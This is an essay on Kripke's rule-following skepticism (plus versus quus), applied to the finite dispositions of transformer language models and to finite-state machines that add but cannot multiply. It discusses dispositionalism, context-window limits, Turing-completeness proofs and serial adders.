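# Kripke's Rule-Following Skepticism and the Finite Dispositions of Neural Networks

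## What the skeptic asks: plus or quus?

Rule-following skepticism is the view that no fact about a speaker makes it true that she means one thing rather than another by her words. The American philosopher Saul Kripke set out the argument for it in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), a book about the later work of Ludwig Wittgenstein. He started from Wittgenstein's remark in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) that any course of action will agree with a rule, given a suitable reading of the rule, and turned it into a challenge about addition. Kripke did not endorse the argument or claim that Wittgenstein would have recognized it. Most early commentators rejected it as a reading of Wittgenstein, as Verheggen recounts in *Kripke's Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language at 40*, but many philosophers thought the problem could not simply be dismissed, whether or not it was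 Wittgenstein's.

Kripke's question about a person also applies to a large language model. Developers train such a model on a finite amount of text, and it answers "125" when a user types "68 + 57 =". What makes it true that the plus sign, as the model uses it, stands for addition?

### The case of 68 + 57

Suppose a speaker has only added numbers smaller than 57. Real adults have added larger numbers, but there is always some number larger than any a speaker has calculated with, and the example works just as well with that number. Someone now asks the speaker for 68 + 57. She works it out and says "125". Kripke's "bizarre skeptic" tells her that she should have said "5".

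The skeptic has no quarrel with arithmetic. He suggests that in the past she used "plus" and "+" for a different function, quus, which Kripke writes with a circled plus sign:

x ⊕ y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57

x ⊕ y = 5, otherwise

In every sum she has done, both numbers were below 57, so all her correct answers are correct for both functions. 68 + 57 is her first sum for which the two functions give different answers. If she meant quus all along and wants to keep using the word as she did before, then "5" is the right answer and "125" is a mistake.

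Checking the calculation does not help the speaker answer the skeptic. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* distinguishes two senses in which "125" may be correct. It is correct arithmetically because 125 is the sum of 68 and 57, whatever anybody thinks or says. It is correct metalinguistically only if the speaker uses "+" for addition. The skeptic accepts the arithmetic but disputes the claim that she uses "+" this way.

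Kripke agrees that the quus hypothesis is wild and no doubt false, but if it is false, some fact must make it false, and the skeptic challenges us to say which. He at first questions only what the speaker meant in the past, granting that "plus" now means plus, because he needs words to state his doubt. *Kripke's Account of the Argument Against Private Language* (Wright, 1984) explains how the doubt later extends to the present. Tomorrow, today will be part of the speaker's past. If nothing in her behaviour or her mind up to and including today could then settle what she meant today, nothing settles it today either.

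Addition is a convenient example because the rule is so clear, but the skeptic's argument applies to other words too. Kripke also invents the word "tabair," which refers to chairs at the foot of the Eiffel Tower and to tables everywhere else. If a speaker has never been to the Eiffel Tower, everything she has called a "table" is both a table and a tabair. The skeptic asks what makes it true that she meant table rather than tabair.

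### What makes it true, and how anyone knows it

On the standard reading, the skeptic asks whether there is any fact about what the speaker meant, though he can sound as if he doubts only whether she can know it. In *The Rule-Following Considerations*, a survey of the debate, Boghossian (1989) calls the problem constitutive because it concerns what it consists in for a speaker to mean something. His evidence is that the skeptic lets the speaker use every fact about her past behaviour, her body and her mental life, with perfect recall. The skeptic would be unlikely to allow this if he wanted to expose the limits of human knowledge.

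This generosity lets the skeptic argue from "she cannot justify it" to "there is no such fact". Wright describes the strategy in stages. The skeptic first identifies where facts about meaning would have to lie if they existed, which Kripke takes to be the speaker's behaviour and mental history. The skeptic then imagines someone who knows everything about both. If even this person cannot justify the claim that the speaker meant plus, then nothing in her behaviour or mental history makes it a fact that she did. Both stages can be questioned, since someone might hold that the facts lie elsewhere, or that a fact could exist which even ideal knowledge of this kind would not reveal.

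Hannah Ginsborg disagrees with the standard reading. According to Verheggen's summary, she thinks the problem starts with knowledge, because the speaker cannot show that "125" correctly continues her earlier uses of "+", and someone who does not know how to continue does not understand the sign. Alexander Miller defends the standard reading against her and treats the skeptic's talk of justification as a dramatic device. The skeptic does not ask for a prediction of what the speaker will say on either reading.

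That last point also separates the problem from David Hume's problem of induction. Hume asked what entitles anyone to expect the future to resemble the past. The sun has risen every morning so far, but that does not guarantee that it will rise tomorrow. Still, there will be a fact about whether it rises, and anyone who waits will see it. Waiting does not help Kripke's speaker, because whether she says "125" or "5" tomorrow, the skeptic will ask whether that answer agrees with what she meant.

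A puzzle by the American philosopher Nelson Goodman falls between Hume's problem and Kripke's. Call a thing grue if it is green before a certain date or blue after it. Until that date, all the evidence that grass is green is equally evidence that grass is grue, so we need some other reason to predict that it will stay green. Yablo (2011) compares the three problems in his lecture notes, *The Kripkenstein Paradox*. Hume asks why the pattern should continue, Goodman asks why the green pattern should continue and not the grue one, and Kripke's skeptic asks why "green", as a given speaker uses it, should not be true of grue things. Kripke drew the contrast in a passage that Hacking (1993) quotes in *On Kripke's and Goodman's Uses of 'Grue'*, where he says that if I meant grue by "green" in the past, then after the date I ought to call the sky green, and not the grass.

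*Some oddities in Kripke's Wittgenstein on rules and private language* challenges the claim that the paradox is new, since Kripke had read Goodman before he found it in Wittgenstein. Kripke's debt to Goodman is plain, since quus is a grue-like function. But Goodman takes the meanings of "green" and "grue" for granted and asks which prediction to trust, while the skeptic puts those meanings in doubt.

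### Two conditions on an answer

Kripke sets two conditions that any fact offered in reply to the skeptic must meet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) calls them the extensionality condition and the normativity condition.

The extensionality condition requires the fact to pick out the right function. The fact must settle that "+" stands for a function whose value for 68 and 57 is 125, and it must also settle the function's value for every other pair of numbers, including pairs the speaker will never encounter. Most philosophers accept this condition.

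Under the normativity condition, any fact that constitutes the speaker's meaning must show why "125" is the answer she *should* give. If she is tired and says "115", we want to say that she got it wrong given what she herself means by "plus". So the fact must set a standard that her actual answers can fail to meet.

Commentators disagree about how much this "should" demands. On Boghossian's modest version, a meaningful word has conditions of correct use, and one ought to be able to read those conditions off whatever fact gives the word its meaning. Others take Kripke to claim that meaning imposes obligations on a speaker regardless of what she wants, and some of them object that it doesn't. Kripke seems to have sided with a weaker claim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Rule-Following and Intentionality* report that in a 2021 seminar in New York he said he had only a hypothetical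 "ought" in mind, presumably of the form "if you want to use 'plus' as you have been using it, answer '125'".

Reiland (2024), in *Rule-Following II*, reads the condition as requiring that a word's meaning guide the speaker in using it and make her use rational from her own point of view. This requires much more than a standard of correctness. A bathroom scale can be right or wrong about a weight, but nothing guides it from its own point of view. A reply to the skeptic on behalf of a machine might therefore satisfy Boghossian's version of the condition but not Reiland's.

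### The candidates Kripke rejects

Kripke's argument proceeds by elimination. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts at least ten candidates for the missing fact, some of them close relatives. These are the main ones, with the gist of his complaint about each:

- Her past use of "plus" consists of finitely many answers, all of which fit quus as well as plus.
- Explicit instructions, such as "count out two heaps of marbles, put them together and count the result", are made of further words, and by "count" she may have meant "quount", which matches counting except where one of the two heaps held 57 marbles or more, and then gives 5.
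- Her dispositions to answer are finite, include dispositions to make mistakes, and imply at most what she will say.
- A machine that embodies her way of adding can break down, and what counts as a breakdown depends on what somebody intended the machine to do.
- Simplicity can help in choosing between two hypotheses about a fact, but the skeptic denies that there is any fact here for the hypotheses to be about.
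- An inner experience, such as a special feeling or image that comes with the word, would not tell her what to do in a new case.
- A primitive state of meaning addition, which reduces to nothing else, may be an irrefutable proposal, Kripke admits, but he calls it desperate, because it leaves mysterious how a state of a finite mind could contain the answer to every sum.
- A Fregean sense, an abstract content of the kind that the logician Gottlob Frege thought speakers grasp, leaves open what makes it true that her mind has grasped the sense of "plus" and not the sense of "quus".

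Sider's teaching handout *Kripke on Wittgenstein* condenses the argument into two premises. The first is that no facts about the speaker determine that her "+" means addition rather than quaddition (Kripke's noun for quus). The second is that if no facts about her determine this, then it is not true that she means addition rather than quaddition. The premises entail the skeptic's conclusion, so a critic has to deny one of them. Critics who reject the first premise either defend a candidate on Kripke's list of facts or object that he left one off too quickly. Verheggen mentions a frequent objection of the latter sort, that the argument rests on an "unargued reductionism". On this objection, Kripke looks for meaning among facts of other kinds, and someone who thinks that meaning is a kind of fact in its own right will not be surprised that he fails to find it there. Critics who reject the second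 premise say that the decisive facts may lie outside the speaker, for instance in how other people use the word.

Kripke found it intolerable to conclude that nobody means anything by any word. In his solution, which he also credits to Wittgenstein, he concedes that the fact the skeptic asks for does not exist and instead describes the conditions under which a community is willing to say that someone means addition.

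### Words and thoughts

The skeptic's question applies to thoughts as well as words. If someone objects that the speaker was thinking of addition, and that her thought gave the word its meaning, the skeptic can ask what made it a thought about addition and not about quaddition.

Wright illustrates the protest with the word "green". Suppose the speaker remembers telling herself that by "green" she did not mean anything that would apply to an object after a certain date only if the object changed colour. That seems to rule out grue. The skeptic replies that by "colour" she may have meant "schmolor", a concept that stands to grue as colour stands to green. Her thought rules out grue only if its own interpretation is already settled, which is what the skeptic has asked her to establish.

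Boghossian gives a more general reason. Philosophers disagree about whether words get their meaning from thoughts or thoughts get their content from words. Either way, he argues, skepticism about one extends to the other, because a doubt about the source carries over to whatever depends on it, and if the doubt applied only to words, thoughts could still give them meaning. He adds that the skeptic can ask his question about anything that has conditions of correctness, whether it is a sound, a mark on paper or a state of the brain.

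Reiland thinks that this moves too fast. People normally use words on purpose, so it makes sense to ask what guides a person's use of a word. But representing a table as a table cannot always be something she does on purpose, because acting on purpose already requires representing things. We therefore need to explain what guides her use of words, but not what guides her most basic thoughts. An answer that fails for words, such as an appeal to dispositions, might still succeed for thoughts. Reiland notes that Boghossian has since changed his mind. An answer must still pick out the right function, though, because a state that represents addition must differ in some way from one that represents quus, whether or not anybody uses it on purpose.

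### Dispositions, finite-state machines and transformers

A disposition is a standing tendency to respond in a certain way in certain circumstances. A fragile glass, for example, is disposed to break if something strikes it hard, even if it never breaks. Similarly, a speaker who has never met 68 + 57 may still be disposed to answer "125". Dispositionalism, the view that a speaker's dispositions to use a word fix what she means by it, relies on dispositions extending to cases that never arise. The dispositionalist must describe a speaker's dispositions without semantic terms, because "she is disposed to use the word for addition" would assume what the skeptic wants explained.

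A finite-state machine is an abstract device with a fixed, finite number of internal states and a rule for moving between them. A turnstile, for example, has two states, locked and unlocked. A coin moves it from locked to unlocked, and a push moves it back to locked after one person has gone through. For each state and input, the rule specifies the next state and the output, if any. The device keeps no record of the past except its current state, so an unlocked turnstile is in the same state whether it has taken one coin today or a thousand. The device is abstract because its states and rule are mathematical, whereas a steel turnstile can jam and stop following the rule.

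Most current large language models are transformers, a kind of neural network. A program first splits the input into tokens, which are short chunks of text from a fixed list, such as a word, part of a word, a punctuation mark or a few digits. The transformer converts the tokens into lists of numbers and passes these through a series of layers, which combine information from different positions in the text. It then outputs a next-token distribution, which gives a probability for each token on the list. After "68 + 57 =", a capable model puts most of the probability on "125", or on "1" if its tokens are single digits.

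A step separate from the network, called sampling, picks one token from the distribution, either by always taking the most probable token or by a weighted random draw. The software adds the token to the text and runs the network again, so an answer of twenty digits may take twenty rounds.

The distribution the network produces for a given text depends on its weights, which in large models are billions of numbers. An automatic procedure sets them during training by going through examples, mostly stretches of text, and adjusting the weights little by little so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability. The weights normally stay fixed after training, so the same input yields the same distribution, apart from small numerical differences between runs. The answers may still differ if tokens are drawn at random from that distribution.

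The context window is the largest number of tokens that a transformer can take into account at once. In current models it is often hundreds of thousands of tokens or more, enough for several novels. But it is still finite, so two numbers with enough digits will not fit.

### The question for a language model

Suppose a language model answers "125" to "68 + 57 =". The training text of a large model contains many sums with numbers above 57, so the skeptic needs a higher threshold for a fair challenge. He can define quus with a threshold larger than any number in the training text or in any sum the model has processed since. Then he asks what fact about the model makes its "+" stand for plus and not for this quus.

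Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, treat the training data as the counterpart of the speaker's finite history of use. Perfect knowledge of a person's past is possible only in a thought experiment, but a developer can come close to the equivalent for a model by keeping the training text, the weights and a log of every answer. No number in those files is labeled "addition", and even if one were, the skeptic would ask what the label meant.

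*Asymmetric Communication* (2026) argues that the model means nothing by "+" and that only the people who read its output mean something by it. On its account, a machine can match the patterns of arithmetic without following the rule of addition, because a rule-follower belongs to a practice in which others can correct her and ask her for reasons. That may be right, but it doesn't answer the skeptic, who says that nothing about a person considered alone fixes what she means either. A philosopher who wants to credit people with meaning and deny it to models has to name a fact that is true of people but not of models.

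Whether the model means plus or quus is a different question from how it will answer sums it has not seen. We can test the model's answers against a calculator, but the results do not settle what it means. A model that answers every test sum correctly may still be computing a function that differs from addition on sums outside the test. Errors on forty-digit numbers do not show that the model means something other than plus, since people make such errors too and we do not conclude that they meant quus.

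Barman and colleagues conflate the two questions in places. They write that a model which has learned only the regularities of its training data will collapse on longer inputs, "as the plus/quus problem predicts". But the problem makes no prediction about behaviour, since the skeptic's challenge still applies when Kripke's speaker gives the expected answer, "125". Barman and colleagues are right that success on a finite benchmark does not establish mastery of a rule, but this is a claim about evidence, which makes it closer to Hume and Goodman than to Kripke. Elsewhere in the paper, they correctly say that Kripke's argument concerns what determines the target rule in the first place.

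Test results are evidence of how the model is disposed to answer. The skeptic grants all facts about these dispositions, including how the model would answer questions nobody will ever type. The dispositionalist claims that these facts are enough to determine whether the model follows the rule for plus or for quus.

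## The argument from finite dispositions, for a person and for a transformer

If quus departs from addition at 57, a dispositionalist can reply that the speaker was already disposed to answer "125" to 68 + 57, so her dispositions fit plus and not quus. Kripke responds by redefining quus so that it agrees with addition for every pair of numbers small enough for the speaker to have any disposition to add them, and gives 5 for every other pair. Her dispositions do not count against this function, because it departs from addition only where she has none.

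Boghossian (2015), in *Is (Determinate) Meaning a Naturalistic Phenomenon?*, calls a number inaccessible if a speaker cannot take it in or process it. Some inaccessible numbers are so long that she would die before working out which number she was looking at. He calls a function quus-like if it matches addition up to some inaccessible number and diverges after that.

### The argument in five steps

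Leave mistakes aside for now, and suppose that the speaker is disposed to answer correctly whenever the numbers are accessible. The argument then runs as follows:

1. If she means plus by "+", some fact about her selects the addition function, which has a value for each of infinitely many pairs of numbers.
2. According to dispositionalism, this fact consists in her dispositions to answer questions of the form "x + y = ?".
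3. She has dispositions to answer such questions for only finitely many pairs.
4. For any finite set of pairs, infinitely many functions agree with addition on that set and differ from it elsewhere.
5. So her dispositions fit infinitely many functions equally well, and they do not select addition.

Premise 1 is the extensionality condition again, and premise 2 states the view under attack. Premise 4 is mathematical. If *a* is larger than every number in the finite set, then for each number *k* there is a function whose value is x + y when x and y are both less than *a*, and *k* otherwise. Each *k* gives a different function, and none is addition.

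Kripke supports premise 3, the remaining premise, with obvious facts about people. If someone asks the speaker for the sum of two enormous numbers, she may shrug, or she may die of old age before the questioner finishes. The philosopher Simon Blackburn objected that finite things can have infinitely many dispositions. A glass, for example, is disposed to break when struck at any of infinitely many places and angles. Boghossian agrees about the glass but denies that the speaker is like it. We can imagine harder and harder blows without changing the glass, but we have to change the speaker to imagine her answering a sum that would take longer than her lifetime to read out.

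This argument relies on a test for dispositions, that someone is disposed to do a thing in certain circumstances only if she would do it in them. The speaker fails the test because she would not give the sum of two inaccessible numbers if asked. C. B. Martin and John Heil, two defenders of dispositionalism, reject the test. Suppose a sorcerer watches over a fragile glass, ready to make it unbreakable the moment it falls. The glass would not break if someone dropped it, but it is still fragile. Perhaps the speaker, too, has dispositions that she would never show. Boghossian replies, following Toby Handfield and Alexander Bird, that the sorcerer is outside the glass, while the speaker's limits belong to her own mind and brain. This reply assumes that nothing inside a thing can block its dispositions, which is plausible but less obvious than the sorcerer example.

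As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, premise 3 means that the speaker has no dispositions about inaccessible numbers. The weaker claim that she has them but we cannot discover them would not help the skeptic, who grants all facts about her dispositions.

### Why Boghossian calls the problem one of indeterminacy

Boghossian draws a weaker conclusion from these considerations than Kripke's skeptic does. He concludes that if naturalistic facts alone fix what we mean, then what we mean is indeterminate. By naturalistic facts, he means facts about a thing's physical make-up and workings, which we can describe without mentioning meaning. The speaker's dispositions rule out multiplication and the original quus, with its threshold of 57. But addition and infinitely many quus-like functions remain, and her dispositions don't favor any one of them over the rest.

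Boghossian gives this argument more weight than Kripke's arguments from error and normativity because it also threatens a weaker form of dispositionalism. A dispositionalist could concede that meaning plus is not the same thing as having a certain disposition, and still hold that meaning supervenes on dispositions, so that two speakers with exactly the same dispositions could not mean different things. Boghossian thinks the error problem leaves this view untouched, since meaning might depend on dispositions in some way that we cannot spell out. The finitude problem threatens it because, if a speaker has no dispositions for the numbers on which plus and quus differ, all her dispositions together do not determine which of the two she means.

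### The same argument for a transformer

Now take a transformer with fixed weights and no tools, a context window of *n* tokens and a vocabulary V, the list of tokens it can read and write. Cui, Wei and He (2026), in *Position*, describe such a network as a single fixed function:

T: strings of *n* tokens from V → probability distributions over V

Software fills up any shorter input with blank padding, so strings of fewer than *n* tokens are covered too. Leaving out the padding, we can count the possible inputs by adding up the strings of each length, where |V| is the number of tokens in the vocabulary:

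N = |V| + |V|² + … + |V|ⁿ

With 100,000 tokens in the vocabulary and a window of one million, N is about 10^5,000,000. For a small enough network, we can write down the whole function. Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models as Markov Chains*, trained a network with two tokens, 0 and 1, and a window of three. It has 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 possible inputs, and the researchers recorded its probabilities for each one. In their training sequence, each digit depended on whether the sum of the previous three was even. That rule has only eight cases, one for each three-digit input, so a table of the network's 14 inputs includes them all. No finite table could include every case of addition, because there are infinitely many.

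GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, already has far too many possible inputs to list in a table. Zekri and colleagues estimate that there are about 10^9632 ways to pair one of its inputs with a next token, while its training text contained about 5 × 10^11 tokens. The first figure is an upper bound, which is enough for the finitude argument. Most strings of tokens are gibberish, and *Memory as a Markov Matrix* (2026) estimates that there are far fewer sensible inputs, because only a few words can follow a word like "cat".

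The premises carry over as follows:

1. If the model's "+" stands for plus, some fact about the model selects the addition function, with its infinitely many cases.
2. According to dispositionalism, this fact consists in the distributions that the model produces for the strings it can take in.
3. There are N such strings, so the model has dispositions to answer "x + y = ?" for only finitely many pairs.
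4. Infinitely many functions agree with addition on those pairs and differ from it elsewhere.
5. So the model's dispositions do not select addition.

Premise 3 follows from a transformer's specification, whereas for a person it rests on what we know about brains and lifespans and on a disputed view of what dispositions are. Blackburn's example of the glass doesn't help here, because the network has only N possible text inputs. If a user types a number too long for the window, the software either refuses it or cuts something off. The network never receives the missing digits, so they can't affect its output distribution.

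### A window of one million tokens

Suppose that the window holds one million tokens, that each token of a number holds three digits, and that "+" and "=" take one token each. The two addends and their sum must all fit. An addend of *d* digits takes about *d*/3 tokens, and so does the sum, sometimes with one more for a final carry. Together they need about *d* tokens, and the longest addends that fit have 999,996 digits each. Reading one such number aloud at a digit per second would take more than eleven days.

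The limit is higher if one addend is short. For a sum such as x + 1, the window has to hold only two long numbers, x and the answer, so x can have almost 1.5 million digits. The window limits the combined length of the question and its answer, so no single number marks where the accessible sums end.

To be safe, the skeptic should set his threshold higher still. If x has two million digits, the question "x + 1 =" fits in the window, and the model can start on an answer that it has no room to finish. The opening digits of that answer could already show whether it was giving the sum or "5". But a number of more than three million digits does not fit in the window at all. The matching quus is therefore:

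x ⊕ y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 10^3,000,000

x ⊕ y = 5, otherwise

No question that a user can write out in ordinary digits, and no part of any answer to it, distinguishes this function from addition.

### Powers, wording and chance

The phrase "in ordinary digits" matters because a user can also type "10^3,000,000 + 10^3,000,000 =" in a few tokens, and a capable model will answer "2 × 10^3,000,000", not "5". Its dispositions are therefore evidence against the quus just defined. With powers in the notation, the accessible numbers also no longer run from zero up to some limit without gaps. For example, 10^20,000,000 has a short name, but most of the roughly 10^10,000,000 smaller numbers with ten million digits have no name that fits in the window, because only about 10^5,000,000 strings fit in it.

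Boghossian faces the same complication for people and gives two replies. Even with powers, there is still a largest number that we can compute with. Besides, we introduce powers by definition, using words whose meaning must already be settled. The second reply is less convincing for a language model, which picks up the power sign and the plus sign from the same text, without anyone having defined one in terms of the other for it. But the first reply is enough. In any fixed notation, finitely many strings name finitely many numbers, one of those numbers is the largest, and the skeptic can set his threshold above it. (The notation does have to be fixed. If all of English were allowed, "the smallest number that no string of a million tokens names" would be a short name for a number that has no short name.)

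The wording of a question raises a separate problem for the dispositionalist. A model may answer "68 + 57 =" correctly but get the same sum wrong inside a word problem, or after a page of sums with mistakes in them. It has a separate disposition for every string in which the question might occur, rather than a single one for the pair 68 and 57. The dispositionalist has to say which of these strings count without describing them as "those that ask for the sum of 68 and 57", because that description is semantic. He could avoid semantic terms by counting only one bare format with no other text before it, but it is hard to see why what the model means should depend on that format alone. His choice does not affect the finitude argument, since N already counts every string.

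Finally, a transformer's dispositions are probabilistic. If the software draws tokens at random, "5" usually has some small chance of coming out even for 68 + 57. We might say that the model is disposed to give the answer it reaches by always taking the most probable token, or the answers that random draws will very probably produce. For long sums, the model can be disposed to give the correct answer under the first definition but not the second. Suppose the correct token has a probability of 0.9999 at every step. Always taking the most probable token yields the correct sum. But a sum of a million digits takes about 333,333 tokens, and the chance of drawing all of them correctly is 0.9999^333,333, or about 3 in 10^15.

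One theoretical result gives a reason to expect less certainty on longer inputs, but it doesn't show that a real model's outputs must be uncertain for sums that fit within its window. *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* (Qiao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proves that changing one token, other than the last, in an input of length ℓ can alter the output scores of a transformer with L layers by at most a constant times (ln ℓ)^(L−1)/ℓ. This bound goes to zero as ℓ grows, whereas changing one digit of an addend always changes the sum. But for a network of 32 layers and an input of a million tokens, the expression exceeds 10^29, which is too large to rule anything out. Whichever definition of a disposition we prefer, it can still draw on only N distributions.

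### Three limits on length

How far a model can add can refer to any of three lengths. The trained length is the length of the longest addends in its training examples. The reliable length is the longest addends it can add with dependably correct answers. The window length is the longest addends for which the question and answer fit in the context window. A model might be trained on addends of up to 20 digits, add reliably up to 30 digits, and have room in its window for a million.

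If a skeptic proposes that the model computes a quus function that departs from addition just above the trained length, the dispositionalist can appeal to what the model would answer on longer sums. Barman and colleagues respond by asking how anyone knows that the disposition is a plus disposition and not a quus disposition. That is a question about knowledge, and for sums that fit within the context window, we can find out by typing them in and looking at the answers.

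For sums that are too long for the model to add reliably but still fit in its window, the model does have dispositions, but many are to give wrong answers. These answers rarely fit a quus function that returns 5 for every such sum. They fit some irregular function, and the error problem is that a plain dispositionalist has to say the model's "+" stands for that function. Barman and colleagues find such errors on sums that fit easily within the models' windows, with accuracy on addition collapsing soon after the trained length.

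The model lacks dispositions only for sums too long to fit in its context window, and the finitude argument applies only to those sums. A larger window fits longer sums, but the longest that fits is still finite, and there is always another quus that differs from addition just beyond it.

### What the proofs of Turing-completeness assume

Computer scientists have proved that transformers are Turing-complete, which seems to contradict premise 3. Barman and colleagues cite a well-known proof, published in 2021 by Jorge Pérez and others. A Turing machine is an abstract device that follows a finite list of rules for reading and writing symbols on an endless tape. A class of devices is Turing-complete if, for every function a Turing machine can compute, some device in the class can compute it too. Addition is one such function, so if transformers are Turing-complete, it seems that some transformer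 must be able to add any two numbers.

However, the proofs are about transformers that nobody could build. According to a survey by Cui and colleagues, a 2019 paper by Pérez and others assumes that the window grows with the input and with every token the network writes, and that the numbers inside the network have unlimited precision. A single number with unlimited precision can store as much text as a whole tape, whereas a 16-bit number in a real chip can take at most 65,536 different values. Qiao and colleagues describe the 2021 proof as needing only logarithmic precision, which means that the number of digits grows slowly as the input gets longer. But even then the precision has to keep growing, and in a deployed model it is fixed.

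Cui and colleagues argue that such a proof provides a family of transformers, with larger members for longer inputs. They compare it to a family of electronic circuits. Engineers can design an adding circuit for numbers of any given length, but a circuit with eight input wires for each number can't add nine-bit numbers. Each member covers finitely many sums, so only the family as a whole covers them all. The skeptic can also ask which family a given model belongs to, since the same model could belong both to a family whose larger members add and to one whose larger members compute quus.

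Fixed precision would be an obstacle even if the window were unlimited. Qiao and colleagues prove that no single fixed-precision transformer of the common design they study can do arithmetic correctly on inputs of every length, even if it writes out intermediate steps. In the series 10 + 1, 100 + 1, 1000 + 1 and so on, every sum has a different answer, so the network has to keep track of the number of zeros. With limited precision, its codes for the positions of tokens eventually repeat, and the smallest of the weights by which earlier tokens influence later ones get rounded to zero. If the series is long enough, the network will get some sums wrong.

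A proof of Turing-completeness shows only that suitable weights exist, not that training finds them or that a particular model has them. A model that had learned only French poetry would belong to the same Turing-complete class as one that adds well.

Deployed models often have tools and extra memory. Cui and colleagues show that the software around a transformer can matter more than the transformer for what the whole system can compute. If that software can run any program, the system is Turing-complete whichever transformer it contains. But then the relevant dispositions belong to the whole system, in which a calculator program may do the adding. The result also assumes unlimited memory. An actual computer's memory holds finitely many digits, so premise 3 is true of the larger system as well, unless we may describe that system as it would be with unlimited memory.

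## Finite-state machines that can add numbers of any length

A finite-state machine can add integers of any size, although it cannot multiply them. A computer can therefore have finitely many states without there being a largest sum it can do. Dubuque (1997) made both points about finite-state machines in *Turing Machines vs. Real-World Computers*, replying to a contributor to the newsgroup sci.math who had written, "You can't make a computer which can add arbitrary integers", because nobody can build a Turing machine with an infinite tape. The result matters for the finitude argument because a system can be finite in more than one way.

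### An adder with two states

Gerla and Tortoriello (2015), in *On the impossibility to add and multiply*, describe a machine that adds as children learn to add on paper. The digits arrive in pairs, one column at a time, starting with the ones. The machine's state is the carry, which is 0 at the start and is always 0 or 1. For a column with digits *a* and *b* and a carry of *c*, the rule is:

- write the last digit of a + b + c
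- make the new carry 1 if a + b + c is 10 or more, and 0 otherwise

There are 100 possible pairs of digits and two possible carries, so the whole rule fits in a table of 200 entries. To add 68 and 57, we first put a zero in front of each number, which leaves room for a final carry.

| Column, from the right | Digits | Carry | Total | Digit written | New carry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 and 7 | 0 | 15 | 5 | 1 |
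| 2 | 6 and 5 | 1 | 12 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 and 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The machine writes 5, then 2 to its left, then 1, which makes 125.

The same 200 entries work for numbers of any length. The carry never exceeds 1, because the largest possible total is 9 + 9 + 1 = 19. And after any number of columns *k*, this equation holds:

(last k digits of x) + (last k digits of y) = (number written so far) + carry × 10^k

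In the example, 8 + 7 = 5 + 10 after the first column, and 68 + 57 = 25 + 100 after the second. If the equation holds after one column, it also holds after the next, because the rule only splits the next total into a digit to write and a carry to keep. The extra column of zeros brings the carry back to 0, so the number written at the end is the sum.

Longer numbers take more time but no more states, because the machine doesn't use a digit again after adding its column. Engineers build the binary version as a circuit called a serial adder. Iowa State University's *Serial Adder and Arbiter Circuit*, a set of lecture slides, contrasts it with the usual adding circuit, which needs all the digits at once and so can add only numbers up to a fixed length. The serial adder takes one pair of digits at a time, and the part that does the adding has two states, one for a carry of 0 and one for a carry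 of 1.

### When one number comes after the other

Someone who types "68 + 57 =" enters all of the first number before the second. No finite-state machine can add numbers of every length if they are entered in this order.

Suppose a machine has 1,000 states and starts its answer only after the equals sign. There are 10,000 possible first numbers from 0000 to 9999, so at least two of them must leave the machine in the same state. If 2718 and 3141 do, and "+ 5 =" follows each, the machine goes through the same states and gives the same answer both times. The sums are different, so at least one answer is wrong. A machine with more states fails in the same way on longer numbers. To add all numbers of up to *d* digits, the machine needs at least 10^d states, one for each possible first number.

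Checking a sum is no easier for a finite-state machine than working it out. The University of Notre Dame's *Homework 3* (2023), for a course on the theory of computing, asks students about the same binary sums in two layouts. When the three numbers are stacked in rows, a finite-state machine can read the columns and check whether the bottom row is the sum of the other two, but it can't check a sum written in a line, as in "x = y + z".

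A solution from the University of Washington uses the equation 2^p = (2^p − 1) + 1. In binary, the left side is a 1 followed by *p* zeros, and the right side is a string of *p* ones, plus 1. Suppose that a machine with *p* states accepts every true equation. Over the first *p* digits, its state can be recorded *p* + 1 times, once before the first digit and once after each digit. The machine has only *p* states, so it must be in some state twice. Repeating the digits it read between those two visits brings it back to the same state, so it accepts the longer equation too. But that equation is false, because the left side is now larger and the right side is unchanged.

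Even when the machine reads both numbers together, one column at a time, the order of the columns matters. Suppose it starts from the left and has to write one digit per column. The sums 4999 + 5000 and 4999 + 5001 differ only in the last column, yet the first answer is 9999 and the second is 10000. The machine would have to write the first digit before reading the column that determines it.

*Repeat After Me* (Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues, 2024) proves a related result about neural networks with a fixed-size memory, such as Mamba. The result concerns copying, which a machine must also do to answer "x + 0 =". A network with S possible memory states can correctly copy at most a fraction S/10^d of all *d*-digit strings. With a million states, it can copy at most 1% of eight-digit strings. Transformers escape this bound because their working memory grows with the text. In an experiment,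 both kinds of network were trained on strings of up to 50 tokens. As strings grew longer than that, the accuracy of the fixed-memory networks quickly fell to zero, while that of the transformers declined more slowly.

### Why no finite-state machine can multiply

Multiplication is impossible for a finite-state machine even if the digits arrive in paired columns, lowest first. Powers of two in binary make the proof short. The number 2^m is a 1 followed by *m* zeros, and its square is a 1 followed by 2m zeros. Suppose a machine with *k* states has to multiply 2^m by itself, writing one digit per column:

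1. It reads *m* columns of two zeros, then a column of two ones, and after that only columns of two zeros, which we add to leave room for the answer.
2. The only 1 in the correct answer comes *m* columns after the column of ones. The machine has to write zeros in all the columns between.
3. After the column of ones, the input no longer changes, so each state settles what the machine writes and which state comes next. With only *k* states, it must return to an earlier state within *k* steps, and from then on it goes round in a loop.
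4. If *m* is larger than *k*, the machine has to write at least *k* zeros before the 1. By then it has been in every state that it will ever reach on this input, and has written a zero from each. So it goes on writing zeros and never writes the 1.

A machine with 100 states therefore cannot square 2^101. Gerla and Tortoriello prove the same result with powers of ten. They also compare the methods children learn for addition and long multiplication. A child who is adding has to remember only whether there is a carry, but when she multiplies, she writes a new row for each digit of one of the numbers and has to keep all the rows until the end.

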